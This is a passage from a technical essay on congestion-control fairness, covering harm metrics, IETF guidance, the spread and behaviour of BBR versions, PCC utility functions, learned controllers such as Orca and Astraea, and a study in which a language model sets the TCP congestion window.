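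They also disputed the goal. They wrote that people didn't generally agree that Internet users should get what they pay for, and that a system that let richer users starve poorer ones during congestion would be undesirable. They disagreed with Briscoe about the length of flows, too. It seemed acceptable to them that someone who keeps a connection open for ten hours may get the same average rate as someone who uses one for ten minutes.

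B's other advantage is the number of flows. Floyd and Allman listed this among the questions on which engineers had no consensus, along with how much a flow should lose for having a long round-trip time or crossing several congested links. They also weren't sure how rough the equality could be, and asked whether a tenfold difference between flows using different protocols might be acceptable. Their defence therefore works best where most people open similar numbers of connections, and it doesn't give anyone grounds to tell B to stop at two.

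Their strongest evidence was that the Internet worked, and they knew of no reports of frequent collapse or intolerable unfairness. This supports keeping a cheap system over adopting an expensive one, but it doesn't show that users would have been worse off under Briscoe's system.

### Harm to existing traffic

Ware and colleagues' 2019 proposal addresses the narrower question of whether a company may use a new congestion control algorithm on the public Internet. Requiring perfectly equal rates would be too strict, because even flows that run the same existing algorithm often don't get them. Requiring the new algorithm to be TCP-friendly would preserve the weaknesses that people want to fix.

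They suggested measuring the damage. Let *x* be a flow's performance when it runs alone and *y* its performance with a competitor. Then

harm = (*x* − *y*) / *x* where more is better, as with throughput

harm = (*y* − *x*) / *y* where less is better, as with delay

Throughput harm and delay harm both run from 0 for no harm to 1 for the greatest possible. In Ware and colleagues' example, a video call gets 15 Mbit/s with a delay of 40 milliseconds until a roommate starts a large transfer. The call then gets 10 Mbit/s with a delay of 50 milliseconds, so the throughput harm is 0.33 and the delay harm is 0.2.

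On the 21 Mbit/s link, A would get 21 Mbit/s alone but gets 1 alongside B, a harm of 20/21, or 0.95. B loses only 1 of the 21 Mbit/s it would get alone, a harm of 0.05. Under the proposed test, a new algorithm is acceptable if it harms existing traffic no more than existing traffic harms itself. B's flows are existing traffic, so the test allows the harm they do to A. If B switched to a new algorithm that left A with 0.5 Mbit/s, the harm to A would rise to 0.98, and the algorithm would fail the test. The test compares algorithms and takes the number and length of flows as given, so it doesn't address Briscoe's complaint.

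"No more than existing traffic harms itself" can mean several things, and Ware and colleagues considered three versions:

- A new algorithm may do as much harm as the worst that any existing traffic does. They rejected this as too loose, because one rare pattern of traffic that starves its neighbours would entitle the new algorithm to starve them all the time.
- It may do as much harm as the old algorithm would do when carrying the same traffic. They considered this too strict. If the old algorithm gives long flows 75% of a link and short flows 25%, short flows using the new one could never have more than 25%.
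- It may do as much harm as either of two competing old flows does to the other. In the same example, a short flow could then do up to 0.75 harm to a long one. They preferred this version, but thought it needed more work.

Ware and colleagues also left open whether to judge by average or worst results, how common an old algorithm has to be to deserve protection, and whether anyone should enforce the limit on harm. The limit also changes over time, because once a new algorithm is common, the harm its flows do to one another becomes part of the standard for its successors. They saw this as an advantage, since the test would outlast today's algorithms. But it also lets a company large enough to make its algorithm common change the standard.

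Harm figures from different situations also aren't comparable. If a third flow joins two others and all three share equally, each of the first two loses 33% of its throughput. If a fourth joins three, the loss is 25%, though the sharing is just as good. In their 2026 paper, Ware and colleagues therefore subtract the harm that equal sharing would cause, and call the result relative harm. For A it is zero, because equal sharing among 21 flows would also take 20/21 of the link from A. This makes equal flow rates the baseline again for long flows. The scale can also make a serious loss look small. With the new algorithm that left A 0.5 Mbit/s, relative harm would be only 0.02, though A's transfer would take two minutes instead of one.

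For short flows, relative harm is the harm done by the new algorithm minus the harm done by the old one. On a 25 Mbit/s link, three short flows using the first version of BBR did 0.53 harm to a long CUBIC download, measured in data received. Three short CUBIC flows did 0.26, so the relative harm was 0.27.

Zapletal and Kuipers (2023) proposed measuring slowdown instead, in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*. They found that unequal flow rates didn't by themselves cause slowdown, and concluded that the inequality wasn't inherently a problem.

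### What the IETF now asks of new algorithms

In March 2025, the IETF issued *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst. It replaced guidelines that Floyd and Allman wrote in 2007, when the IETF's work on congestion control still focused mainly on TCP. The new document largely reflects the harm measure. An important consideration is whether a new algorithm could do more harm to flows sharing a bottleneck than the IETF's existing standards do. Harm includes added delay and packet loss as well as lost capacity.

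Reviewers must also consider whether the algorithm could starve other flows, and how it affects short and long flows. Under extreme congestion, the algorithm should either stop sending or slow to one packet per round trip and then wait increasingly long between packets. The first version of BBR failed the requirement to avoid high packet loss, because several BBR flows sharing a link caused sustained losses when the buffer was smaller than about one and a half times the bandwidth-delay product. Later versions addressed this problem.

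Duke and Fairhurst set no numerical limit on harm and don't require strict friendliness to standard TCP or CUBIC. Instead, IETF participants weigh the evidence case by case. Duke and Fairhurst give equal rates a smaller role, in tests of how flows using the same new algorithm share a link, and acknowledge that even there the comparison isn't always useful. They don't require measuring how much congestion each user causes.

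The guidelines apply to algorithms whose designers want the IETF to publish them. Under them, experimental algorithms shouldn't be the default in any software, and operators should use them only where they can measure the effects and switch them off. But designers don't need the IETF's approval to release an algorithm, and Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that the two most successful new algorithms were released without it. For example, CUBIC's designers described it in a research paper in 2008, and it became the default in Linux, but the IETF didn't make it a proposed standard until 2023.

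## BBR and QUIC: new rules chosen by large firms

BBR is another algorithm that spread without IETF approval. Google introduced it in 2016 and deployed it on its own servers. Google needed nobody's agreement, because only the sender's software sets a flow's rate. When people watch a video or download a file, the company that runs the server therefore chooses the congestion control.

With TCP, the congestion control algorithm is set in the server's operating system. Philip and colleagues report that Linux offers ten algorithms usable on the Internet, and a company can select any of them for its own machines. Changing the default for everyone is harder. According to *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025), that depends on consensus among Linux developers, and no single body has full authority over it.

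QUIC gives a company still more freedom. It is a transport protocol that runs over UDP inside the application, so the company can change its congestion control in an ordinary software update, without touching the operating system. Philip and colleagues note that the code behind a web site may change dozens or hundreds of times a day. A company can therefore correct a bad algorithm quickly, but its developers can also make their traffic more aggressive without noticing, because they measure the experience of their own users and not of others on the link. By 2019, Google had put BBR into Linux and into the QUIC code of Chromium, the project behind its Chrome browser. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues report in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019) that BBR was also the default for YouTube, which carried over 11% of Internet traffic.

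### How BBR sets its rate

CUBIC and standard TCP speed up until they lose packets. BBR instead estimates two properties of the path: the bottleneck's bandwidth, from the highest rate at which data has recently got through, and the round-trip time without a queue, from the lowest recent measurement. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, describe its four phases:

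1. **Startup.** The sender doubles its rate every round trip until the delivery rate stops rising.
2. **Drain.** It slows down to remove the queue it has just built, until it has one bandwidth-delay product (BDP) in flight.
3. **ProbeBW.** It spends most of its time in a cycle of eight round trips. It sends at 1.25 times the estimated bandwidth for one round trip, at 0.75 times for the next, and at the estimated bandwidth for the other six.
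4. **ProbeRTT.** Every ten seconds, it cuts its data in flight to four packets for about 0.2 seconds, so that the queue can empty and reveal the true round-trip time.

The sender also never has more than two estimated BDPs in flight. On a 10 Mbit/s path with a 40-millisecond round-trip time, one BDP is 50 kilobytes, so the cap is 100 kilobytes, or about 67 packets of 1,500 bytes.

BBR does not use packet loss in either estimate. Suppose the 10 Mbit/s path loses 1% of packets at random. When BBR probes at 12.5 Mbit/s, 12.4 Mbit/s survives, which still fills the link, so the estimate stays at 10 Mbit/s. A standard TCP flow on this path would reach only 3.6 Mbit/s, according to the throughput formula. BBR should stop tolerating loss at a rate of about 20%, because a probe at 1.25 times the estimate then delivers no more than the estimate. *When to use and when not to use BBR* (Cao, Jain and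 colleagues, 2019) does report a "cliff point" beyond which BBR's useful throughput drops abruptly.

Ignoring packet loss harms others only when the loss comes from a full queue. Mishra and colleagues summarise earlier tests with short queues, in which BBR's probes repeatedly overflowed the queue and the CUBIC flows gave up more capacity each time.

### A fixed share of the link

In a test that Google presented in 2016, one BBR flow and one CUBIC flow shared a 10 Mbit/s link with a queue of 32 BDPs. BBR got 40% and CUBIC 60%, so BBR appeared to take less than an equal share. Ware and colleagues ran the same test with 16 CUBIC flows, and the single BBR flow still got 40%. Each CUBIC flow got less than 4%, when an equal share would have been 5.9%.

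The cap explains why. When BBR competes with loss-based flows, it pushes them aside until its data in flight reaches the cap, which is twice its rate times its estimate of the round-trip time. A flow's data in flight equals its rate times the actual round-trip time, so BBR stops growing when the actual round-trip time is twice its estimate.

Take the round-trip time without a queue as 1, and suppose the queue holds *X* BDPs and is always full. The actual round-trip time is then 1 + *X*. In ProbeRTT, BBR withdraws its own packets, but the other flows' packets stay in the queue. If those flows together have a fraction *p* of the queue, BBR measures 1 + *pX*. Setting 1 + *X* = 2(1 + *pX*) gives

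*p* = 1/2 − 1/(2*X*)

This is also the loss-based flows' combined share of the link, regardless of how many there are. With a queue of 32 BDPs, *p* is 48%, which leaves 52% for BBR. BBR spends about 1.5 of every 10 seconds in ProbeRTT, mostly waiting for the long queue to drain, which reduces its share to about 44%. With a queue of only one BDP, the loss-based flows' share is zero by this formula.

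Researchers disagree about how accurate this model is. Mishra and colleagues found errors of at least 30% in shorter queues and attributed them to the model's assumption that the queue is always full. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on a public research network with queues of 1 to 64 BDPs and found a typical error of seven percentage points. Its flows ran for 1,000 seconds, compared with two minutes in Mishra and colleagues' tests, so some of the disagreement may come from flows that had not yet settled. Both groups agree that the cap determines BBR's share.

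### How widely companies use it

The usual figures for BBR's spread come from a 2019 census of the 20,000 most popular web sites. Mishra and colleagues say in their 2022 slides that 18% of the sites used BBR, while APNIC's *The game theory behind running CUBIC and BBR on the Internet* (2021) gives 22%. Some of the sites using BBR send a lot of data, so estimates of its share of traffic were much higher, at around 40%. (This is unrelated to the 40% of a link in Ware and colleagues' test.) Sarpkaya and colleagues still relied on the 2019 estimate in 2025.

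*Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu et al., 2024) provides more recent but much narrower evidence. It lists the algorithms used by ten video, file-transfer and web services tested in 2023. Eight of the ten used some version of BBR, and four of those eight belonged to Google. The other two were Netflix, which used NewReno, a form of standard TCP, and Microsoft's OneDrive, which used a version of CUBIC.

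### Will everyone switch?

Companies such as Dropbox and Spotify gave higher throughput as a reason for adopting BBR. Mishra and colleagues asked what happens if every site chooses whichever of CUBIC and BBR gives it higher throughput. If BBR flows as a group get a roughly fixed share of a link, each flow gets less as the group grows, and at some point CUBIC becomes the better choice.

Their model corrects Ware and colleagues' by using the queue that CUBIC leaves after a loss, when BBR is most likely to measure a low round-trip time. Suppose a BBR flow and a CUBIC flow share a link with a buffer of three BDPs, and each holds half of it. CUBIC then has 1.5 BDPs in the queue and 0.5 in transit, for a total of 2. After a loss it keeps 70% of this, or 1.4 BDPs, with 1 in the queue. BBR therefore measures a round-trip time twice the true minimum. Its cap is consistent with an actual round-trip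 time of four times the minimum, which is what a full buffer produces, so an even split is stable.

The same equations apply to groups of flows if all the CUBIC flows lose packets together. For ten flows on a 100 Mbit/s link with this buffer, they give:

| Flows using BBR | Each BBR flow (Mbit/s) | Each CUBIC flow (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
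| 8 | 6.3 | 25 |

Five BBR and five CUBIC flows are a Nash equilibrium, because a flow that switched in either direction would drop from 10 to 8.3 Mbit/s. BBR's share of the flows at equilibrium falls as the buffer grows, from 63% with two BDPs of buffer to 34% with ten and 30% with thirty. If the CUBIC flows lose packets at different times, the equilibrium has more BBR flows, about six of the ten in the example.

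Mishra and colleagues tested these predictions with 50 flows on links of 50 and 100 Mbit/s, with round-trip times of 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds. The equilibria they found fell within the predicted range except in the deepest buffers. They concluded that BBR was unlikely to replace CUBIC completely in the near future.

The model assumes that all flows have the same round-trip time, last long enough to settle, and share a buffer that holds at least one BDP. Mishra and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that content delivery networks serve most traffic from nearby. When they mixed round-trip times of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, they still found equilibria, in which the flows with the shortest round-trip times used CUBIC.

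They also explain why lower delay may not persuade sites to switch. Flows on the same link share a queue, and in their tests the queueing delay hardly fell until every flow used BBR. A site that switches alone can therefore increase its throughput but can't shorten the queue.

In a mailing-list thread, *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Taht, 2022), Neal Cardwell of Google, one of BBR's designers, objected to the assumption that flows are long. On real links, short transfers start and stop, causing brief losses. He calculated that on a broadband path with a 30-millisecond round-trip time, a CUBIC flow can't use a fair share of 25 Mbit/s if such losses occur more often than about every two seconds. On the 10 Gbit/s path described earlier, losses have to be at least 40 seconds apart. Cardwell wrote that BBR was meant to withstand these losses, not to get more bandwidth than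 CUBIC when long transfers compete.

Another participant, Sebastian Moeller, replied that new arrivals are a good reason for existing flows to slow down. Cardwell agreed, but objected that Reno and CUBIC make the same fixed cut whether a round trip has lost one packet or many. If he is right about how often short flows disturb long ones, BBR can use capacity that CUBIC leaves idle. This advantage wouldn't disappear as more sites adopted BBR, so the equilibrium would contain more BBR than the model predicts.

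In an experimental study, Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) argued that *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*. Mishra and colleagues' reasoning allows for this, because CUBIC flows would keep switching to BBR until none were left if BBR flows got more than an equal share in every possible mix. Their equations give this result when the buffer holds just one BDP. Sarpkaya and colleagues, who include Srivastava, Fund and Panwar, cite the 2023 study for the point that small changes to BBR's code can greatly alter its behaviour. An equilibrium calculated for one release of BBR may therefore not hold for the next.

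BBR and CUBIC flows may never settle into a stable division of bandwidth. Scherrer and colleagues trace the swings between them to ProbeRTT, the phase in which BBR measures the round-trip time. If CUBIC has a large window during this phase, the queue doesn't empty, and BBR's estimate comes out too high (by 34% in one test). This raises BBR's cap on data in flight for the next ten seconds, which drives CUBIC's window down. The next measurement is accurate, so BBR's cap falls and CUBIC recovers. One algorithm can still get more throughput on average over the cycle, but a site that measured for only a few seconds could misjudge which one.

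### What Google changed

In March 2019, Google's engineers listed faults in the first version of BBR (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, *BBR v2*, 2019), including low throughput for Reno and CUBIC flows that shared a bottleneck with long BBR transfers. The list also noted that BBR ignored both loss and ECN marks.

Version 2 responds to both signals and lowers its limit on data in flight when it loses packets. Cardwell explained in the mailing-list thread that if packets are being dropped but data still arrives as fast as before, the sender reduces its window slightly and keeps its rate; if the delivery rate has fallen too, it cuts both substantially. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that version 2 usually got less than its fair share against a single loss-based flow, except against Reno in deep buffers. CUBIC filled the buffer and caused losses, which kept version 2's limit low.

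Google introduced version 3 in July 2023 to correct this and other problems. It keeps probing for bandwidth after a loss and stops only when the rate of loss or marking passes a threshold, or when the link is full. In Sarpkaya and colleagues' tests against a single loss-based flow, version 3 got close to its fair share in small buffers, which was more than version 2 got and less than version 1 did. In deep buffers, it got less than its share against CUBIC and more against Reno.

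Five version 3 flows and five loss-based flows split the link slightly less equally than with version 2 but more equally than with version 1. Earlier tests by others had found version 3 less fair than version 1 when the buffer held one BDP. Sarpkaya and colleagues suggest that the longer round-trip time in those tests, 100 milliseconds, gave CUBIC too little time to recover between losses. They tested only long transfers and ran each experiment three times, so their results don't establish how version 3 behaves on the Internet.

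Version 1 also took most of the capacity when it competed with version 3 on links with small buffers. A company that upgrades can therefore lose throughput to companies that don't.

### Live services in competition

Philip and colleagues built *Prudentia* to test whole services, because a service's algorithm is only one of the things that affect how it shares a link. They loaded two live services together over a link of 8 or 50 Mbit/s, with a 50-millisecond round-trip time and a queue of about four bandwidth-delay products. They tested each pair at least ten times, for ten minutes each time. The losing service got 72% of its max-min fair share on average. Even when both services were the same, the average was 88%.

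The file service Mega harmed competing traffic the most. On the 50 Mbit/s link, a OneDrive download running beside it got about 4 Mbit/s, or 16% of its 25 Mbit/s fair share. This is the lowest figure in the *Prudentia* results, though it is higher than the tenth mentioned in the group's later paper. Mega used five connections, all apparently running BBR. YouTube's video servers used version 1 of BBR over a single QUIC connection, yet on the 8 Mbit/s link their competitors got 117% of their fair share on average. Philip and colleagues think this is because YouTube picks from a fixed set of video qualities and prioritizes a stable picture.

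The number of connections doesn't fully explain Mega's effect either. When competing with five plain BBR flows, CUBIC and NewReno flows got 80–90% of their fair share, but against Mega they got only 22–27%. Dropbox, which uses BBR, instead got 33% against the plain flows and almost 90% against Mega. Mega fetches a file in batches of five pieces and waits for a whole batch to finish before it starts another. Dropbox speeds up quickly enough to use the gaps between batches, while CUBIC and NewReno are still recovering when the next burst arrives.

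These tests covered only 12 services under two sets of network conditions. They show that real products can share bandwidth unequally, but not how often people's connections are busy enough for this to matter.

### Defection or improvement?

The first version of BBR came close to cheating in the sense defined earlier. It didn't slow down when it lost packets, and it gained capacity from flows that did. Cao and colleagues found that BBR was often unfair to competing flows in the conditions where it performed well. It would also have failed the harm test described in the previous section, at least in Ware and colleagues' example, because it took 40% of the link when a seventeenth CUBIC flow would have taken about 6%.

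BBR also fixed faults in the old rules. *BBR evaluation at a large CDN* (APNIC, 2019) describes a content delivery network's trial in which BBR transfers finished sooner and with less variation in delay. In *Prudentia*, 40–90% of the packets in video calls exceeded the recommended delay when the calls competed with services that used loss-based algorithms. Of the services that used BBR, only Mega delayed the calls much. CUBIC had also already broken the rule that BBR broke. Mishra and colleagues attribute CUBIC's success partly to its unfriendliness to Reno, which left operators who cared about throughput little choice but to switch.

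Google doesn't seem to have intended the unfairness. Its test with one CUBIC flow had given CUBIC the larger share, and its engineers called the low throughput of competing flows a fault months before the press criticism of October 2019. Philip and colleagues credit Google with fixing the problem quickly after that criticism, but work on version 2 had begun before it. The fix was incomplete, since YouTube's video servers still used version 1 in 2023, though they did little harm in *Prudentia*'s tests.

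The first version was therefore an improvement but also, in effect if not in intention, a defection. Version 3 is much easier to defend, because it responds to loss and its adopters can lose capacity to people who keep the old version. Mega has a weaker case than either, since engineers have long known that parallel connections take capacity from others. Philip and colleagues declined to judge any service morally, because most of the operators they spoke to about unfair results were surprised. But they thought a company deserved harsher judgement if it knew about a problem and failed to fix it, and they later reported that Mega still hadn't fixed this one.

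## Congestion control learned by machine

Google's engineers could list BBR's faults and correct them because they had written its rules. The designer of a learned controller instead chooses an objective, such as high throughput with little delay, and a computer finds congestion control behaviour that scores well on it. Researchers have built four kinds of learned controller.

| Kind | Where the rule comes from | Examples |
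|---|---|---|
| Computed offline | A program searches for a good rule before anyone uses it | Remy |
| Adjusted while running | The sender keeps trying different rates and moves towards those that score better | PCC Allegro, PCC Vivace |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | A neural network practises on many links and receives a reward for good results | Aurora, Orca, Astraea |
| Language model | A model trained on text sets the window, or writes the rule | TCP-LLM |

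### Remy and PCC

Keith Winstein and Hari Balakrishnan published Remy in 2013. Its user describes the expected network, including the number of senders and the speed of the link, and states an objective. Remy then simulates many possible rules and keeps the best. *PCC* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2014) points out that the rule does worse when the real network differs from the description. Remy's model also left out random loss.

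Their own system, Performance-oriented Congestion Control (PCC), needs no description of the network. A sender finds its rate by experiment:

1. It tries a rate 1% above its current one and a rate 1% below, each for about two round trips.
2. It measures throughput and loss at each rate and combines them into a single number, the utility.
3. It repeats both trials in random order. If the same rate wins twice, the sender moves to it. Otherwise it stays where it is and tries larger steps, up to 5%.
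4. It continues in the winning direction, in growing steps, until utility falls.

The version that Dong, Li and colleagues (2015), in *PCC*, presented at a conference later became known as PCC Allegro. Its utility function is

*u* = *T* × *S*(*L* − 0.05) − *xL*

where *x* is the sending rate, *L* the fraction of packets lost and *T* = *x*(1 − *L*) the throughput. *S*(*y*) = 1/(1 + e^(*αy*)) acts as a switch. With *α* at 100 or more, it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as loss passes 5%.

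Without the switch, the function would be *T* − *xL*, so a lost packet would subtract as much as a delivered packet adds. Tom Kelly and colleagues' selfish senders had this same payoff in the case where ten of them lost 44% of their packets. The loss rate under this payoff approaches 50% as the number of senders grows, but the switch keeps it below about 5%.

Dong and colleagues proved that if *n* senders share one bottleneck and all use this function, with *α* at least 100 and at least 2.2(*n* − 1), there is exactly one stable set of rates, in which every sender has the same rate. They also proved that a simple version of the adjustment rule brings every sender within about 2% of that rate. The proof assumes that senders adjust in step and ignores delays in measurement.

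Suppose A sends at 90 Mbit/s and B at 10 on a 100 Mbit/s link, and each tests its own rate while the other holds still. With *α* = 100, the function gives:

| | Utility at 1% less | Utility at 1% more |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88.5 | 87.8 |
| B | 9.83 | 10.01 |

A does better by slowing down and B by speeding up, because A's extra 1% overloads the link nine times as much as B's. Under AIMD, both would get the same signal, and their shares would even out only because of how they respond to it. PCC senders can use almost any step size and still move towards equal rates.

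### Senders with different objectives

The senders in this theorem are selfish only in that each maximises its own utility. The designer built a penalty for packet loss into that utility, and an owner who wants a different utility can get it by changing a single line of code.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, introduced a successor that also counts delay:

*u* = *x*^*t* − *bxG* − *cxL*

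where *G* is the speed at which the round-trip time is rising, *t* is between 0 and 1, and *b* and *c* set the penalties for rising delay and for loss. Senders with the same constants again reach equal rates on a single bottleneck.

They also studied senders with different penalties, using the function *x* − *cxL*/(1 − *L*). If the network's owner wants a sender to have a certain rate, the owner sets that sender's *c* to the link's capacity divided by that rate. Two senders with *c* = 2 therefore get half the link each. But on the public Internet each sender's owner sets its *c*. Solving for the equilibrium with two senders gives:

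| *c* for A and B | A's share | B's share | Packets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 and 2 | 71% | 29% | 14% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Each owner gets more throughput by halving *c*, whatever the other does. If both halve it, they get equal shares again and the link drops a quarter of their packets.

In 2015, Dong and colleagues tested other utility functions only with fair queueing. One function from the 2014 version, throughput multiplied by (1 − *L*), suits very unreliable links. It let a sender get at least 97% of the achievable throughput on a link that lost half its packets. In a shared first-in-first-out queue, a sender with less than half the traffic could always raise this utility by sending faster, however many packets the router dropped, so three or more equal senders would never stop speeding up.

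TCP flows also behave as if they had a different objective. Allegro accepts loss of up to about 5%, but by the throughput formula, a standard TCP flow with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds can reach only about 0.64 Mbit/s at that loss rate. In 2014, Dong and colleagues acknowledged that "unfriendly interaction with TCP is unavoidable" on the public Internet. They compared a PCC flow with a low standard, a bundle of ten TCP connections, which they described as a common selfish practice. They found that as the number of competitors grew, PCC left more for an ordinary TCP flow than the bundles did.

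PCC's throughput was at least ten times CUBIC's on 41% of 510 Internet paths. Dong and colleagues argued that PCC couldn't have taken that much from other traffic, because most links are idle most of the time. CUBIC's slow recovery from random loss probably accounts for much of the difference. But by 2018, Dong and colleagues called this version of PCC, Allegro, "highly aggressive towards TCP", and they designed its successor, Vivace, to leave more bandwidth for TCP.

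### What a reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent's neural network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The trained network is called a policy. For congestion control, the agent observes recent delay, throughput and loss, then changes the sending rate or window.

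Aurora (2019) learned its policy in a simulator. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) note in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* that Aurora's published tests sent one flow over one path, which shows how well a controller fills a link but not how it shares it with other flows. In their own earlier tests, Aurora performed poorly when several flows competed.

Orca (2020) adds a learned policy to CUBIC. CUBIC adjusts the congestion window with every acknowledgement, and the learned policy corrects the window at longer intervals. The policy's reward is based on "power", throughput divided by delay. Orca's designers expected fairness to follow from this reward and from CUBIC's AIMD behaviour.

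A reward of this kind counts only the flow's own results. Suppose an agent and another flow each have 50 Mbit/s, and the agent tries to reach 90. If the other flow yields and drops to 10, the queue and the delay stay the same, so the agent's power rises by 80%. If the other flow doesn't yield, the agent might reach only 60 Mbit/s while the delay doubles, and its power would fall by 40%. The reward therefore favours taking capacity from flows that yield and giving way to flows that don't. An agent that trains alone never encounters either kind, so its training gives it no reason to share capacity with them.

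### Tests against CUBIC

Mazilu and colleagues tested four learned controllers and BBR version 3 against CUBIC on an emulated 100 Mbit/s link, using the trained models the designers had released. One of the learned controllers, Sage, was trained on recordings of existing Linux algorithms, some chosen to show friendly sharing with CUBIC. In each test, a CUBIC flow started first and the competing flow joined a quarter of the way through. The researchers varied the round-trip time from 20 to 200 milliseconds, ran each test five times and measured the last 500 round trips. In the table, buffer sizes are multiples of the bandwidth-delay product (BDP).

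| Competing with one CUBIC flow | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Takes nearly everything | Shares much better | Usually gets less than CUBIC |
| Sage | Takes more than CUBIC, with wide variation | Gives up most of the link | Gives up most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly even at most round-trip times | Gets almost nothing above 140 ms | Gets almost nothing above 60 ms |
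| Vivace | Gets less than CUBIC | Gets less than CUBIC | Gets less than CUBIC |
| BBR version 3 | Takes most of the link | Takes most of the link | More even at long round-trip times |

Learned controllers don't always take more than their share of bandwidth. In a small buffer, CUBIC keeps losing packets and backing off while the delay hardly changes, so a penalty for delay does little to restrain a learned controller competing with it. In a large buffer, CUBIC fills the queue, and the delay penalty makes the learned controller send less. Mazilu and colleagues offer this explanation for Astraea, though they caution that it is hard to establish why a neural network behaves as it does.

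The outcome can also depend on which flow starts first. With a buffer of one BDP and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, Orca and CUBIC reached equal shares if CUBIC started first, but Orca took over the link if Orca started first. Orca relies on the lowest delay and highest bandwidth it has observed, and it can't measure either properly on a link that CUBIC has already filled.

Mazilu and colleagues also ran one flow of each kind against several CUBIC flows. On a link with a 30-millisecond round-trip time and a buffer of 0.2 BDP, a single Orca flow got nearly 100 times as much bandwidth as the average CUBIC flow, and an Astraea flow got at least ten times as much. The hand-designed BBR version 3 got two to three times as much.

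Orca also often divided bandwidth unfairly between its own flows, so keeping a classical rule underneath didn't preserve that rule's fairness. When two Orca flows shared a link with a buffer of one BDP, one consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other.

### Training for fairness

Astraea (2024) trains several agents together on the same link and rewards them partly for sharing it evenly. In Mazilu and colleagues' tests, two Astraea flows shared a link almost equally under conditions within the training range, which covered round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. When one flow had a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds and the other up to 200, Astraea was the fairest of the algorithms they tested, including CUBIC.

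Astraea's fairness declined when both flows had round-trip times above the training range. With four flows at 200 milliseconds, the flow that started first kept much of the link's capacity. Astraea's designers had reported better results, but Mazilu and colleagues found fair queueing switched on in the designers' released configuration files. If the published tests used those settings, some of the fairness may have come from the emulated router.

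Researchers also disagree about paths with several bottlenecks. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a relation between rate and delay to Astraea's learned policy and concluded that the policy would be extremely unfair to flows on such paths. Mazilu and colleagues ran one flow across three bottlenecks, each shared with another flow, and found that the flows' shares of bandwidth were close to proportionally fair within the training range. Three bottlenecks may be too few to reveal the problem, or the fitted relation may not describe the policy accurately in those conditions.

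Jury, a successor to Astraea, aims for fairness outside the range of conditions it was trained on. Its neural network receives only changes in loss and in round-trip time relative to the path's normal value, so it can't tie its behaviour to particular link speeds. The network outputs a range of possible rate changes, and a formula written by Jury's designers picks a value from that range according to how much of the bottleneck the flow already occupies. Fairness therefore depends partly on the formula and not only on what the network learned. Jury's published results show it working far beyond its training conditions, but Mazilu and colleagues couldn't obtain what they needed to test it.

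Other recent designs rely even more on existing algorithms. Mutant switches to whichever one works best at the moment, and ORC pairs a learning agent with BBR to keep the agent's experiments from doing worse than BBR alone.

The older learned policies perform badly when network conditions change, which is one reason for this caution. When the bandwidth and round-trip time of an emulated link changed at random every ten seconds, Astraea used less than half of the available capacity and Sage used even less, while CUBIC did best. Astraea treats any rise above the lowest delay it has observed as congestion, so it slows down even when the path has simply become longer. But under random loss of up to 5%, the learned controllers kept sending while CUBIC's rate stayed low.

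### A language model sets the window

Some researchers have used language models to choose between existing algorithms or to modify the rules of one. In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) instead let a model set the congestion window directly. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in two-minute simulations. One simulated link had a steady capacity of 10 Mbit/s, and three others followed recordings of mobile bandwidth in New York.

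In the limited design, NewReno handled start-up and lost packets. The program queried the model only when delay passed a threshold, and at most once every two seconds. The model received recent window sizes, round-trip times and throughput, and returned a new window size. On the steady link, the design kept throughput at 9.99 Mbit/s and reduced the average round-trip time from NewReno's 126 milliseconds to 93.

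The model never raised the window and either left it unchanged or cut it by exactly half. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of increases to the trigger, because the program queried the model only when the network already looked congested. They attribute the 50% cuts to pretraining on textbooks and classical algorithms, and say their instructions didn't specify that figure. But the prompt they published limits any reduction to 50%, and a later rule repeats the limit. The model may have cut as far as the prompt allowed.

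In a more general design, the program consulted the model after every 800 acknowledgements and after most losses, and the model did raise the window. The new prompt also told it to be fair to other senders. Qin and colleagues then had three senders share each link, as percentages of its capacity:

| Link | Three model-controlled flows | Two model-controlled flows, then BBR |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 26, 36, 37 | 24, 27, 48 |
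| Long Island | 33, 35, 28 | 9, 39, 48 |
| 7 train | 33, 29, 34 | 15, 21, 61 |
| Q train | 42, 27, 29 | 22, 11, 66 |

Qin and colleagues write that the average shares of model-controlled flows differ by less than 5%, but in their figures the gap reaches 15 percentage points on the Q train link. BBR took well over a third of every link. The model can't easily do better with the numbers it receives, because a new competitor and a drop in the link's capacity both appear as rising delay and falling throughput. If it slows down, it gives up bandwidth to any new competitor, and if it speeds up, it may overload a link that has just become slower.

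Qin and colleagues then made the controller more aggressive without retraining the model. They added two short sentences to its prompt, telling it to raise the window sharply, "like Bbr", when its throughput and window were low. On the Q train link, BBR's share fell from 66% to 50%, and the average round-trip time for the three flows rose by less than a millisecond.

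## Why voluntary restraint lasted

Programmers could make TCP more aggressive long before they had machine learning. Jacobson wrote that slow start and congestion avoidance took three lines of code each. Those lines were as easy to delete as to add. Nagle had warned in 1985 that cooperation tends to break down as the number of participants grows. The Internet has since grown from a few hundred networks to billions of devices. But most senders still slow down when the network is congested, and the collapses of the 1980s haven't come back.

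### What survived and what changed

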